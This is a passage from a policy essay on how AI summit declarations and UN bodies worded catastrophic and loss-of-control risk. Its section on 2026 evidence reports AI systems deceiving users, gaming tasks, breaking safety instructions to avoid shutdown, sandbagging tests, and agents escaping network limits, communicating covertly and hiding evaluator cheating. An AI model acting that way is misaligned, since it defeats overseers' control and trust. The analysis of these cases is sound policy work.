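Underestimates, by contrast, can badly hurt a forecaster's score. Someone who gives an event no chance receives an infinite penalty under the logarithmic rule if it happens. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that a forecaster who is unsure which of several values is right does best to report one near the top of the range. They also suspect that the people who make these estimates are already inclined to worry. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can transform the world, and the forecasting community overlaps with a movement that takes extinction risk very seriously.

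This is a good argument against treating 3% as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the true figure is lower. F and G show that exaggeration would go undetected, not that anyone has exaggerated. Narayanan and Kapoor mention in a footnote that forecasters may also have reasons to underestimate the risk, but they set those aside because they place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is fair when the proposal is a law. A non-binding declaration restricts nobody, so its drafters have no similar excuse for considering errors in only one direction.

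Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to "cut the charade of quantification", but none of the intergovernmental texts gave a probability. They also call the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction "admirably blunt", though they strongly disagree with it. Their argument is therefore a reason to keep "10%" out of a declaration, but not to leave out the risk.

It does damage the threshold for warning. When a warning could avert the whole of a loss fifty times its own cost, that threshold was about 2%, and the two medians in the tournament lie on either side of it. A drafter who wanted the formula to settle the matter would get opposite answers from the AI experts and the forecasting experts. (Both medians refer to extinction, and a catastrophe that left survivors must be at least as likely.)

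Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing when they say that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase" existential risk. People can sometimes know the direction of an effect without knowing its size, but that takes an argument, which they defer to a later essay. They advise choosing policies that do more good than harm "even if the risk is negligible". A sentence frankly admitting what nobody knows could well meet that standard, since it would impose little burden and would remain true if the danger turned out to be tiny.

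### What 348 experts feared in May 2024

From 13 to 25 May 2024, the UN AI Advisory Body polled people on how concerned they were that each of 14 kinds of harm would worsen substantially in the next 18 months. It had them answer on a scale from 1 (not concerned) to 5 (very concerned) and did not ask for probabilities. The table combines the top two ratings and leaves out people who gave no opinion.

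| Kind of harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to information integrity | 78% |
| Use in armed conflict by states | 75% |
| Inequality from concentrated control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by non-state actors | 72% |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalised groups | 67% |
| Use by states that harms individuals | 65% |
| Human rights violations | 61% |
| Use by companies that harms customers | 61% |
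| Inaccurate information in critical fields | 58% |
| Environmental harm | 55% |
| Violation of intellectual property rights | 54% |
| Harm to workers | 52% |
| Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems | 42% |
| Unintended interactions among several AI systems | 38% |

Loss of human control fell under unintended autonomous actions, which came second from last. That ranking appears to support the Advisory Body's decision to write mostly about other things, but a large minority of respondents (42%) were either concerned (26%) or very concerned (16%). Another 26% were somewhat concerned, and only 14% were not concerned at all. The members also noted that one in six of those very concerned about unintended harms expected AI agents to bring some of the most surprising or significant changes in risk by 2025, though this was probably only nine to sixteen people.

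The main text leaves out a regional difference that appears in the annex. On unintended autonomous actions, experts from outside the UN's Western group averaged 3.28 on the five-point scale and experts from inside it averaged 2.95, one of the widest regional gaps in the poll. This counts against the view that loss of control is a preoccupation of rich Western countries. The average on this item was almost the same for the 127 respondents with experience of training or developing AI as for the other 221.

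The 18-month horizon makes the ranking hard to use as evidence about catastrophe. An expert who accepted the tournament's 3% median for extinction and spread it evenly over the years from 2024 to 2100 would put the chance in the next 18 months at about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700. That expert could truthfully tick "slightly concerned" while believing that extinction by AI was among the most important problems in the world. If the expert also thought the risk would grow as AI improved, the 18-month estimate would be even lower.

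The wording of the question also favoured familiar harms. Disinformation was already common in 2024, so experts could easily imagine it spreading further. Loss of control had hardly happened at all, and an expert who took it seriously would have had to imagine something new appearing within a year and a half. The scale also measured concern, which combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, and the Advisory Body can't separate the two afterwards. Biological weapons had no item of their own. A respondent who feared them would probably have chosen malicious use by non-state actors, which gave crime and terrorism as examples, so the 72% for that item may reflect worry about anything from fraud to an engineered epidemic.

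The organisers also drew their invitation list from their own office's contacts and the Advisory Body's, including people who had attended the Body's specialist sessions, and added others whom early respondents recommended. The Advisory Body lists 19 of those sessions between late March and late May 2024. Three were on peace and security, two each on agriculture and standards, and others on subjects such as education, children, gender, health and faith. No session title mentioned loss of control or frontier AI, although people may have discussed them under "open-source and technology direction" or in the security sessions.

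The members called the result a "strong, balanced global sample". It was balanced by nationality and gender, with 175 respondents from the Western group and 173 from elsewhere, but they did not balance it by specialism, which may matter more here. Respondents drawn from AI safety conferences would probably have put autonomous action much higher, but they would have been no more representative. The Advisory Body also doesn't say how many people declined to answer. For a separate survey on AI's opportunities that August, it reports more than 1,000 invitations and 121 replies, a response rate of about 12% at most. If the May poll had a similar rate, those who replied could easily have differed from those who didn't.

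The experts may still have been right about the 18 months they were asked about, which ended in November 2025. The most serious incident involving autonomous agents that the UN's scientists have examined so far began the following May. The poll gives a reasonable picture of what the Advisory Body's contacts expected in the near term.

### When the evidence itself is biased

Casper and colleagues reply to the call for more evidence by asking who produces it. Companies decide what to disclose about their own systems, and Microsoft never published an account of what had gone wrong with Bing Chat. Academic research also depends heavily on industry. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues cite a study by Abeba Birhane (later a member of the Advisory Body) and colleagues, which examined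 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 and found far more emphasis on technical performance than on user rights or ethical principles.

Some harms are also harder to study than others. Researchers can test whether a chatbot insults an ethnic group, but they have much more trouble predicting in a laboratory what millions of people and companies will do with a system once it is released. Past use is a poor guide to failures without precedent. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues believe those successes encouraged engineers to neglect safety warnings.

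They also point out that industries have often asked for more evidence in order to delay regulation. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to do nothing about tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", which sounds much like recent objections to AI laws.

The comparison with tobacco is the weakest part of the reply. It casts doubt on the motives of people who ask for evidence, but people with a stake in the outcome can still be right that the evidence is missing. By 1965 doctors had followed large numbers of smokers and counted how many became ill, while nobody in 2023 had similar evidence about AI catastrophes. The point about measurement also applies to harms that already exist, since one of the main examples Casper and colleagues give is subtle discrimination by language models.

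The point about disclosure is stronger. If the companies that run frontier models can withhold bad news, governments can learn less from the absence of published incidents than they could in, say, aviation. Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that published opinions exaggerate the danger while Casper and colleagues are right that published evidence understates it. A drafter who accepted both claims would be wary of any estimate, and just as wary of treating a lack of incidents as a sign of safety.

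This dispute is mainly about regulation. Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, and they propose 15 objectives for such rules. One of the articles they criticise, by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, asks for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal policy". Even someone who agreed with Bommasani's group could accept a frank sentence in a summit declaration, because such a sentence is not highly committal.

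The other main reply is that proof may come too late to act on, a problem called the evidence dilemma. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published in July 2026, attributes the dilemma to AI developing faster than the evidence about it. The General Assembly had created the panel of 40 experts the year before.

The dilemma alone doesn't justify a stronger warning about AI, because it applies to any sudden disaster that anyone can imagine. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late, but point out that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion. Anyone who applies the dilemma to AI needs a further reason to take AI risk more seriously than an alien invasion.

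In 2024, well-funded companies were openly trying to build systems more capable than people, and a considerable share of researchers in the field thought the result might be disastrous. The Advisory Body wrote that no one understood AI's inner workings well enough "to fully control its outputs or predict its evolution". Nobody could say that about a bridge or an aircraft whose builders were seeking approval for public use. These facts are specific to AI, though they don't yield a probability.

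### Silence and stated uncertainty in 2023–24

A drafter who had weighed all this in 2024 could have written that experts disagree about whether future AI systems could escape human control with catastrophic results, that nobody can reliably estimate the probability, and that no known method guarantees control. All three statements were true at the time, and Narayanan and Kapoor had argued for the second at length.

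The evidence did not support a stronger statement that catastrophe was likely or that AI was already close to causing one. Saying nothing about the risk did not reflect the evidence either, and it leaves readers to guess at the drafters' reasons. When experts disagree, describing their disagreement accurately is more informative than leaving it out.

Drafters have to choose which risks to include, and a harm on the scale of mass death, which many specialists take seriously and the technology's builders cannot rule out, deserves a sentence more than most of what these documents contain. One can object that even a carefully hedged mention makes a danger seem more credible, and that a declaration listing every speculative risk would be useless. That objection is a good reason to keep the sentence short.

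The evidence in 2023 and 2024 was thin enough to justify words such as "potential" and "could". The Bletchley governments had good reason to decline to say how likely catastrophic harm was, and the Seoul ministers had good reason to ask for more data. The Advisory Body's interim report also does fairly well by this standard, because it mentions the concern and the debate about it together. The final report does worse. The body's members knew that experts were divided and that nobody could fully control the technology, but they mentioned these points in separate places and then turned to the near term. They could have combined them in one plain paragraph without any new evidence.

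### What the evidence looked like by 2026

By late 2025 the case for concern rested less on opinion. Scher and colleagues could cite documented examples, from laboratories and ordinary use, of models lying to users and exploiting flaws in the tasks developers set them. These failures were mostly small, but they happened despite developers' efforts to prevent them, which made the theoretical worry about control easier to take seriously.

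In its July 2026 report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI went further than the Advisory Body had, warning that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and effective ways of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The panel found that reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems were lacking and that evidence of agents violating instructions was accumulating. In laboratory tests, AI systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading models were also getting better at recognising when they were being tested and at producing misleading results, which makes the tests less trustworthy.

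The sentence about catastrophe is still hedged. The Panel attached no probability to "may", and the examples that follow include fraud and financial manipulation alongside biotechnology, so "catastrophic" seems to cover a wider range of harm than mass death or social collapse. But the sentence has some weight as scientific opinion, because co-chair Maria Ressa said the Panel deliberately took a cautious approach and included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

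The co-chairs put more stress on the lack of any guarantee of safety. Bengio, the other co-chair, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. That is true but is weak evidence by itself, because scientists can seldom guarantee that a new technology will never cause a disaster. The observed cases of agents disobeying instructions are better evidence.

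A much larger incident was under way while the Panel was finishing that report. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks bypassed restrictions on their network access and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also communicated with each other when they were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. The Panel examined the incident in a September brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, and called it one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of one route to loss of control.

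The Panel offers two readings in the press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). The obvious lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious possibility is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they are doing.

Weak security may explain how the agents got so far, but it doesn't explain why they tried to hide their cheating. Concealment matters because most other safeguards depend on people being able to see what an agent is doing. However, these agents were working on cybersecurity tasks, where breaking into a system is close to what the developers were training them to do. An agent trained to book flights or sort invoices might not behave the same way. People also eventually stopped the activity, so it was not a full loss of control,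 though they had clearly failed to constrain the agents reliably.

Bengio said in the press release that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control of an AI system. It must have a goal that people did not intend, be capable of acting on that goal, and operate somewhere that lets it do so. He said all three had now come together outside the laboratory. This is important evidence that the mechanism described in theory can operate in a real company's systems, but it is much less informative about how often this will happen or whether it could grow into a catastrophe. The Panel did not predict severe loss of control or estimate its probability or timing, but it also declined to treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI agents would stay controllable.

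The evidence on misuse is less alarming than the evidence on control. Many people fear that AI will help someone without scientific training produce a biological weapon. A randomized trial reported in 2026 compared 153 laboratory novices, some with help from AI and some without, and found no clear benefit on its main outcome. No direct test of this kind was available in 2023. The result counts against the claim that AI models were already turning beginners into capable laboratory workers.

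The trial can't settle the matter for later systems, because the novices used models from mid-2025, and a trial of that size could miss a moderate effect. It also doesn't show what AI might do for people who already have some training. It is more informative about the models of 2023, which were weaker and presumably gave novices even less practical help. If the governments at Bletchley or the G7 had announced that AI already enabled amateurs to make such weapons, they would probably have been wrong. The Seoul ministers wrote only that severe risks "could" come from a model able to give meaningful help, and the trial doesn't contradict them.

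By the autumn of 2026, the evidence therefore supported a stronger warning about loss of control than it had in 2024. A drafter could write that AI agents had evaded safeguards and concealed their actions in a real incident, and that nobody knew how to rule out something worse from more capable systems. The evidence still didn't support saying that catastrophe was probable, and it gave even less support for omitting loss of control from an official text on advanced AI on the grounds that the danger was merely speculative.

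This stricter standard can't fairly apply to the New Delhi declaration, which governments adopted in February 2026, three months before the incident began and five months before the Panel reported. But its drafters did have the published cases of models deceiving users and resisting their developers' efforts to correct them. They had better grounds for a plain sentence about loss of control than the governments at Bletchley had when they agreed on one in 2023.

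## Did restraint win broader agreement?

The New Delhi declaration's mild wording could be defended on diplomatic grounds, without mentioning evidence. Eighty-eight countries adopted it, about three times as many as had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and a blunter text might have lost some of them. The diplomatic argument is roughly that any participant can block a phrase under consensus drafting, and milder phrases give participants less to object to, so more governments sign. On this argument, the added support gives the text more authority, which makes up for its weaker wording.

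More countries signed on to the summit texts as the wording on catastrophic risk shrank from a plain sentence to almost nothing. Twenty-eight endorsed the Bletchley text in 2023, more than 50 signed the Paris one in 2025 and 88 adopted the New Delhi one in 2026. This fits the idea that restraint won broader agreement, but the counts alone can't show that mild wording brought anyone in. The later hosts also invited more governments and gave more room to investment and access to AI, which interest countries that have no frontier developers.

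Suppose that each government i has a strongest wording it will accept, and call its strength sᵢ. Because any government can block a phrase, the most reluctant signatory sets the limit:

**strength of the text ≤ the smallest sᵢ among the signatories**

Adding a government can lower this limit but never raise it, so the diplomats are right about that much. But drafters gain no signatures by stopping well short of the limit, because every government would have signed the stronger version too. This may be what happened in Seoul, where every government behind the leaders' vague declaration also backed the ministers' far more explicit statement a day later. The ministers' statement had more signatories, but China, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, was not one of them. The more exact wording may or may not be the reason.

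### Breadth and depth

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether agreements with many members must be shallow. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) measure a treaty's depth by how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Other scholars had noticed that states mostly keep their treaties even when nobody enforces them, but Downs and colleagues suspected that this was because the treaties required very little. They imagine a school board member who cuts the music budget, finds few wrong notes at concerts and concludes that orchestras don't need rehearsals, when the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly, a long list of signatures on a declaration may only mean that the text was easy to sign.

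In a model of two countries with tariffs of 100%, an agreement to cut tariffs by 5% holds if each side would punish cheating for two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even the threat of permanent retaliation supports a cut of only about 37%. An agreement with no penalties can therefore require little more of states than they would do anyway, and none of the intergovernmental texts on AI has penalties.

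Downs and colleagues write that a group can set a higher standard and enforce it if it leaves out the states most likely to break the rule, which may be why many deeply cooperative regimes are small. They also describe the Mediterranean Plan, an agreement on marine pollution whose negotiators reached consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping, after which pollution increased. But they say they do not know whether states must choose between a strong agreement and a large one.

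In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, Gilligan (2004) traces the trade-off to the assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. For example, eleven countries around a polluted sea, ranked from most to least willing to clean it up, might vote on a single pollution limit. If all of them join, a majority settles on the limit that the sixth country wants, but if only the first five join, they settle on the stricter limit that the third wants.

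When countries can have different limits, the trade-off disappears. In one of Gilligan's examples, four countries would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty, and a fifth would emit 2.

| | First country, which proposes the treaty | Each of the next three | Fifth country | Total pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Treaty among the first four | 0.47 | 0.33 | 2 | 3.47 |
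| Treaty among all five | 0.51 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.18 |

When the reluctant fifth country joins, the next three cut more in return for its modest reduction, which benefits them. But Gilligan's model assumes that a treaty starts only if every invited country accepts it, so the fifth country can't stay out and enjoy the cleaner sea for free.

Gilligan's challenge doesn't apply to a joint declaration, because every government signs the same words. Consensus also makes the problem worse than in the voting example, because the eleventh country sets the limit instead of the sixth. Drafters can partly avoid this by issuing several texts, as they did in Seoul, and letting each government choose which to sign.

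But depth is about what states agree to do, so a text can be blunt about a danger and still be shallow, as the Bletchley Declaration was. The trade-off gives diplomats who want many signatures a good reason to limit commitments, but a much weaker reason to soften their description of the risk.

Evidence from binding treaties is also mixed. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, studied more than 200 environmental treaties. Treaties with more specific obligations attracted fewer members, but monitoring and enforcement did not deter countries from joining, and offers of assistance encouraged them to join. Bernauer and colleagues conclude that policymakers don't necessarily have to weaken a treaty to attract more members. For trade deals, Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of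 preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off between depth and breadth appears in first agreements among large groups, whose members want different things, and expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. The AI summits, by contrast, produced their strongest sentence on catastrophe at the first summit.

### How "catastrophic" survived at Bletchley

The Bletchley Declaration included the word "catastrophic" because Britain, the summit's host, wanted it there. Milligan and Deutsch (2023), in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI*, reported on a draft dated 16 October, about two weeks before the summit, that warned of "significant, even catastrophic, harm" from the "most dangerous capabilities" of frontier models. Britain had circulated the draft to the other participants and hoped to settle the wording by 25 October.

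Negotiators changed this sentence very little. "Significant" became "serious", which is, if anything, stronger, and the "most dangerous" capabilities became the "most significant" ones. They changed the passage on loss of control much more. According to the draft, AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The governments agreed on "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which could apply to almost any system that does something its makers didn't want.

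The negotiators kept the scale of the harm but made the wording vaguer about how it might happen. This doesn't necessarily mean that a government objected to the idea itself. An official might have removed "seek" because it attributes motives to a machine, or because experts disagreed about whether an AI system would behave that way. Still, the change did soften the warning, and it is the best evidence that consensus drafting had this effect on a warning about catastrophic AI risk.

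The summit won broad agreement without giving up its strongest word, "catastrophic". Milligan and Deutsch wrote that Britain expected people from 28 nations, and 28 countries endorsed the declaration. These included the United States, China, Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria, so the word was acceptable well beyond the rich countries that host most AI companies. Sunak's government had made signing easier in other ways: the draft emphasized AI's "transformative opportunities" in health, education and clean energy, and the final commitments were light. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds the same pairing of opportunity and risk across international texts on AI. The pairing probably helps because governments that care mainly about growth and those that care mainly about safety can each point to the half they like.

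Britain also chose the guests, and a government that disliked the topic could stay away without anyone recording a refusal. Bletchley therefore shows that a determined host could get a varied group, including both leading AI powers, to accept the word "catastrophic", at least in 2023, but not that all 193 members of the United Nations would have accepted it.

### The signatures missing from Paris

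The United States reportedly insisted that the joint statement from the Paris summit in February 2025 not mention existential risk, the environmental impacts of AI or the United Nations. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a member of the AI safety community, cites this report from the Times in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. If the report is right, the Americans used their veto as the diplomatic argument predicts.

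The drafters had left existential risk out of the statement to secure the new administration's signature, but the administration still refused to sign. Observers widely speculated that it disliked the statement's language on diversity and inclusion.

It is less clear that the omission was a concession. The claim depends on one newspaper's account of private talks, and the French hosts had their own reasons for avoiding the subject. They had renamed the event an "action" summit and turned it towards investment. According to Ó hÉigeartaigh, delegates heard from the opening address onwards that existential risk could be dismissed as science fiction, and a leaked draft of the statement mentioned the aims of Bletchley only in passing. France might have left out existential risk whatever Washington said. The published title still included "People and the Planet", which suggests the Americans did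 not get everything they wanted.

Britain did not sign either, and it gave almost the opposite reason. Its government said the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did too little to address harder questions about national security. By that account, Britain stayed out because the text was too weak. But a government that mainly wanted to stay close to Washington might have said the same thing, so the stated reason deserves only moderate weight. Several other countries from the Bletchley process also declined to sign.

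The change in American policy probably mattered more than any wording. The United States had accepted the word "catastrophic" in 2023 under President Biden. By the time of the Paris summit Donald Trump was president, and his vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates, "I am not here to talk about AI safety". Drafters could reasonably have expected in early 2025 that a strong sentence would fail, but they had less reason to think that softening it would win agreement.

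The number of signatures is also a poor guide to authority over frontier AI, as Paris shows. Gilligan notes that the Montreal Protocol on ozone-damaging gases took effect in 1989 with only 29 states and the European Community, which together accounted for 82% of world consumption of the main gases. The equivalent for frontier AI might be computing power. In 2026 the United States had 75% of the capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China had 15%, according to The National. On those figures, the countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration had at least 90% of this capacity, and the larger group that signed in Paris had at most 25%. The shares were probably somewhat different in 2023 and 2025, but not by enough to reverse the comparison.

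Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that governments should discuss safety and security in separate, narrower talks. He expects that a text covering extreme risk, growth, inclusion and present harms together would be watered down on all of them, and he thinks the United States would join a narrow process more readily. Such a process resembles the small club that Downs and colleagues describe. It might well produce a franker text, though countries outside the club would have no part in writing it.

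### Resolution 79/325 and the vote that followed

The General Assembly took the opposite approach and included everyone. On 26 August 2025 it adopted resolution 79/325 by consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, said the group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations. He said this should not be mistaken for a retreat on its priorities, especially capacity-building (help with the skills and infrastructure a country needs to use and govern AI). Denmark's delegate said the European Union was pleased with the consensus.

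At the same meeting, the United States called for a vote on cooperation between the UN and the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and was the only country to vote against it. The United States was willing to oppose a measure alone that morning, yet it let the AI resolution pass.

There was no such consensus on 12 February 2026, when the General Assembly met to appoint the Panel's 40 members and the United States asked for a recorded vote. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Newsday reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China.

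The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than on technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, because of his reported links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

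A serious objection either already existed behind the consensus of August 2025 or developed later. Adoption without a vote shows only that nobody thought the matter worth contesting publicly that day, though diplomats sometimes treat it as agreement. Neither objection in February concerned how strongly anyone had described a risk, and the Panel had not yet published anything. Softer language can't satisfy a government that thinks the UN should not deal with the subject at all, or settle a dispute over a nominee.

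Of the reasons governments gave or reportedly had for refusing these texts and appointments, only the American demand in Paris was about existential risk. In the UN's accounts of the two Assembly meetings, no delegate complains about a warning of catastrophe. This is suggestive but not a proper test, because neither account mentions anyone proposing such a warning.

### Forty experts and a plain sentence

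The Panel is a rare chance to see what a broad group writes when governments do not control the wording. The UN selected the Panel's members from more than 2,600 candidates through an open call and an independent review, according to IT-Online. They come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, as Minkara describes, and serve three years in a personal capacity. Co-chair Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, said that they represent 37 countries, that almost half are women, and that they include physicists, doctors, economists and a philosopher. Most had never worked together, and they wrote their preliminary report in about a month and a half.

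At a briefing on 1 July 2026, Ressa called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. She said that when 40 scientists from different backgrounds have to agree, they build towards the centre rather than drift towards the most alarming claim, and "the most contested findings demand the most evidence and the most negotiation".

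If the report contains only what every member accepts, however, the least worried member determines how strong its warnings can be, and most members are more worried than the text suggests. If the members instead met in the middle, some of them would think the report too alarming. Requiring everyone's agreement also keeps out reassuring findings that some members dispute. Co-chair Yoshua Bengio said at the briefing that some researchers think AI progress has reached a plateau, and a finding that it has would presumably have been excluded too. Ressa's description of the report as the minimum is plausible for the findings about danger, but readers have only her word for it. At the February vote, the British delegate had urged the Panel to agree on how it would handle differences of opinion and to publish the procedure. If it does, outsiders will be able to judge how much the members gave up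 to reach agreement.

Even with this demanding method, the Panel included a sentence warning of possible catastrophe, which shows that a varied group working by consensus can still warn of the worst outcomes. The UN's earlier Advisory Body had similarly varied members and needed only a majority consensus, yet in 2024 it wrote less forcefully about catastrophe than the Panel did two years later. The breadth of the membership does not explain this change, much of which probably came from the evidence becoming stronger in the meantime.

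We can learn much less about governments from the Panel, because its members needed no government's permission for any sentence. It also makes no policy recommendations. Bengio said recommendations would politicise the work and make it less able to provide evidence, because people distort the truth when they mix it with preferences. Ressa thought leaving them out made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila". A reporter objected that climate scientists had spent years describing a problem without telling governments what to do, and that this hadn't worked. Bengio replied that the UN had given the political task to the Dialogue, and that scientists were still free to campaign elsewhere.

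He also mentioned the political wrangling over the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments approve those summaries line by line, which is slow and lets delegations weaken sentences, but also makes it difficult for a government to disown the text later. The AI Panel avoided the wrangling but gave up that advantage, so any government can praise its independence and still ignore its conclusions.

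Still, the governments knew whom they were appointing. Bengio had made his fear of an AI catastrophe public in 2023, and 117 governments voted for a list that included him. They were willing to let experts give a warning that governments had not given themselves. This division of labour can reasonably justify a mild resolution, provided that someone commissions the experts and governments don't change what they write. It doesn't justify a summit declaration that ignores the experts' findings. Governments would have to repeat the Panel's sentence in a text of their own to show that they agree with it.

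### Whose agreement?

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, a week after the Panel reported. More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states took part, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a commentary on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. Attendance was far broader than at any of the AI summits.

Before the Geneva meeting, organisations and individuals sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. IT-Online, which carried the UN's announcement, reported that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and that most other groups put safety first. Drafters who soften a warning to keep governments' support may therefore be moving away from what companies, researchers and civil society groups want.

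The submissions don't measure public opinion, because people chose whether to write, and groups that worry about AI had more reason to do so. "Safety" is also a broad category. Someone who ranked it first may have been thinking of chatbots that harm children or of faulty medical software, and may not have considered loss of control.

The governments in Geneva did share an interest in access to AI. EJIL: Talk! describes universal access to the technology, along with the ability to govern it, as the one recurring theme that could deliver commitments. Governments said very little in their statements about which forum should keep AI development from becoming a risk to peace or security. They also differed on human rights, which the EU, Australia and Uruguay mentioned but Japan, Türkiye, and the Group of 77 and China did not. Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 at the February vote, and its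 difference from the group in Geneva is a small example of how a joint statement can omit a phrase that matters to one member.

Developing countries have a serious case that the earlier agenda lacked legitimacy. The UN made part of this case when it announced the Dialogue, saying that countries with advanced AI sectors have shaped most of the rules, while the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say. Natorski similarly finds that only a few states take an active and continuous part in the most important international work on AI governance. At the Assembly in August 2025, the Group of 77 and China asked for the "full inclusion of developing countries in shaping the future of AI governance". Iran's delegate made a similar demand in February, and China's delegate wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue.

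This argument is persuasive in large part because AI is so unevenly distributed. Countries other than the United States and China share about a tenth of the computing power in the largest clusters. Ressa said that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. For most governments, a declaration about frontier AI therefore concerns other people's machines, while one about access concerns their own hospitals, schools and farms. They also have reason to suspect that limits on the most advanced AI would protect whoever is already ahead. When the countries that produce AI choose which risks to discuss and then ask everyone else to sign, getting many signatures does not mean that the agenda is shared.

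This is a strong argument about who should decide what to do, including who bears the burden of any restrictions, but a weak one for leaving a danger out of a text. A country with no AI industry would still suffer from an engineered epidemic or an attack on the software that runs its power grid, and it would probably have less money and fewer specialists to deal with either. The regional averages in the Advisory Body's poll also showed that fear of uncontrolled AI is not confined to the countries that produce it.

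The developing countries' recorded demands were for a place in the process and help in using the technology. Bernauer and colleagues found that assistance attracts members, which suggests how drafters might have met those demands without weakening the warning. They could have offered computing capacity, training and a share in writing the text, while keeping a plain sentence about catastrophic risk. The Group of 77 had already shown that it would bargain when capacity-building was on offer. Some governments might still have refused such a text, but the UN's accounts of the 2025 and 2026 meetings do not mention anyone proposing one.

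## Would stronger warnings have crowded out present harms?

At Geneva, governments wanted above all to talk about access to AI. Some researchers and campaigners want less talk of catastrophe for a different reason. They think it draws attention away from people AI already harms. This objection became prominent in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4.

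Three days later the DAIR Institute (2023) published a reply from the researchers behind "Stochastic Parrots", a critical 2021 paper on language models. "It is dangerous to distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse," they wrote. They complained that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms, including the exploitation of workers, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the paper, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

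That June the journal Nature ran an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes its view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The editors also thought that talk of all-powerful AI suits technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted people to concentrate on known problems such as misinformation, biased outputs and the loss of privacy. Two researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute wrote that focusing on imagined long-term risks "does a disservice to the people and the planet" that AI affects now.

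These critics claim that warnings of catastrophe reduce public concern about present harms, use up agenda space and money, and favour large developers. A survey can test the first of these three claims, but it is little help in finding out what ministers discuss or who profits from a new rule.

### Sorting risks by who is vulnerable

The UN AI Advisory Body kept attention on present harms without arguing that catastrophe was unlikely. It started from who could be harmed, so that governments would ask who is at risk, where, and who should be held accountable. Ranking risks by severity would have put an engineered epidemic near the top and biased hiring software far below it. Sorting them by cause might have separated malicious use from accidents.

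The classification's main example is children, who generate a third of the data and will grow up surrounded by AI. Looking at AI from their position led the Body to recommend child impact assessments, a ban on using children as experimental subjects, and research on how AI affects their development over time. A ministry starting from a general entry on "privacy" might have missed these. The classification also covers predictive policing, access to jobs and housing, dependence on other people's technology, and "underuse of AI", which harms people the technology never reaches.

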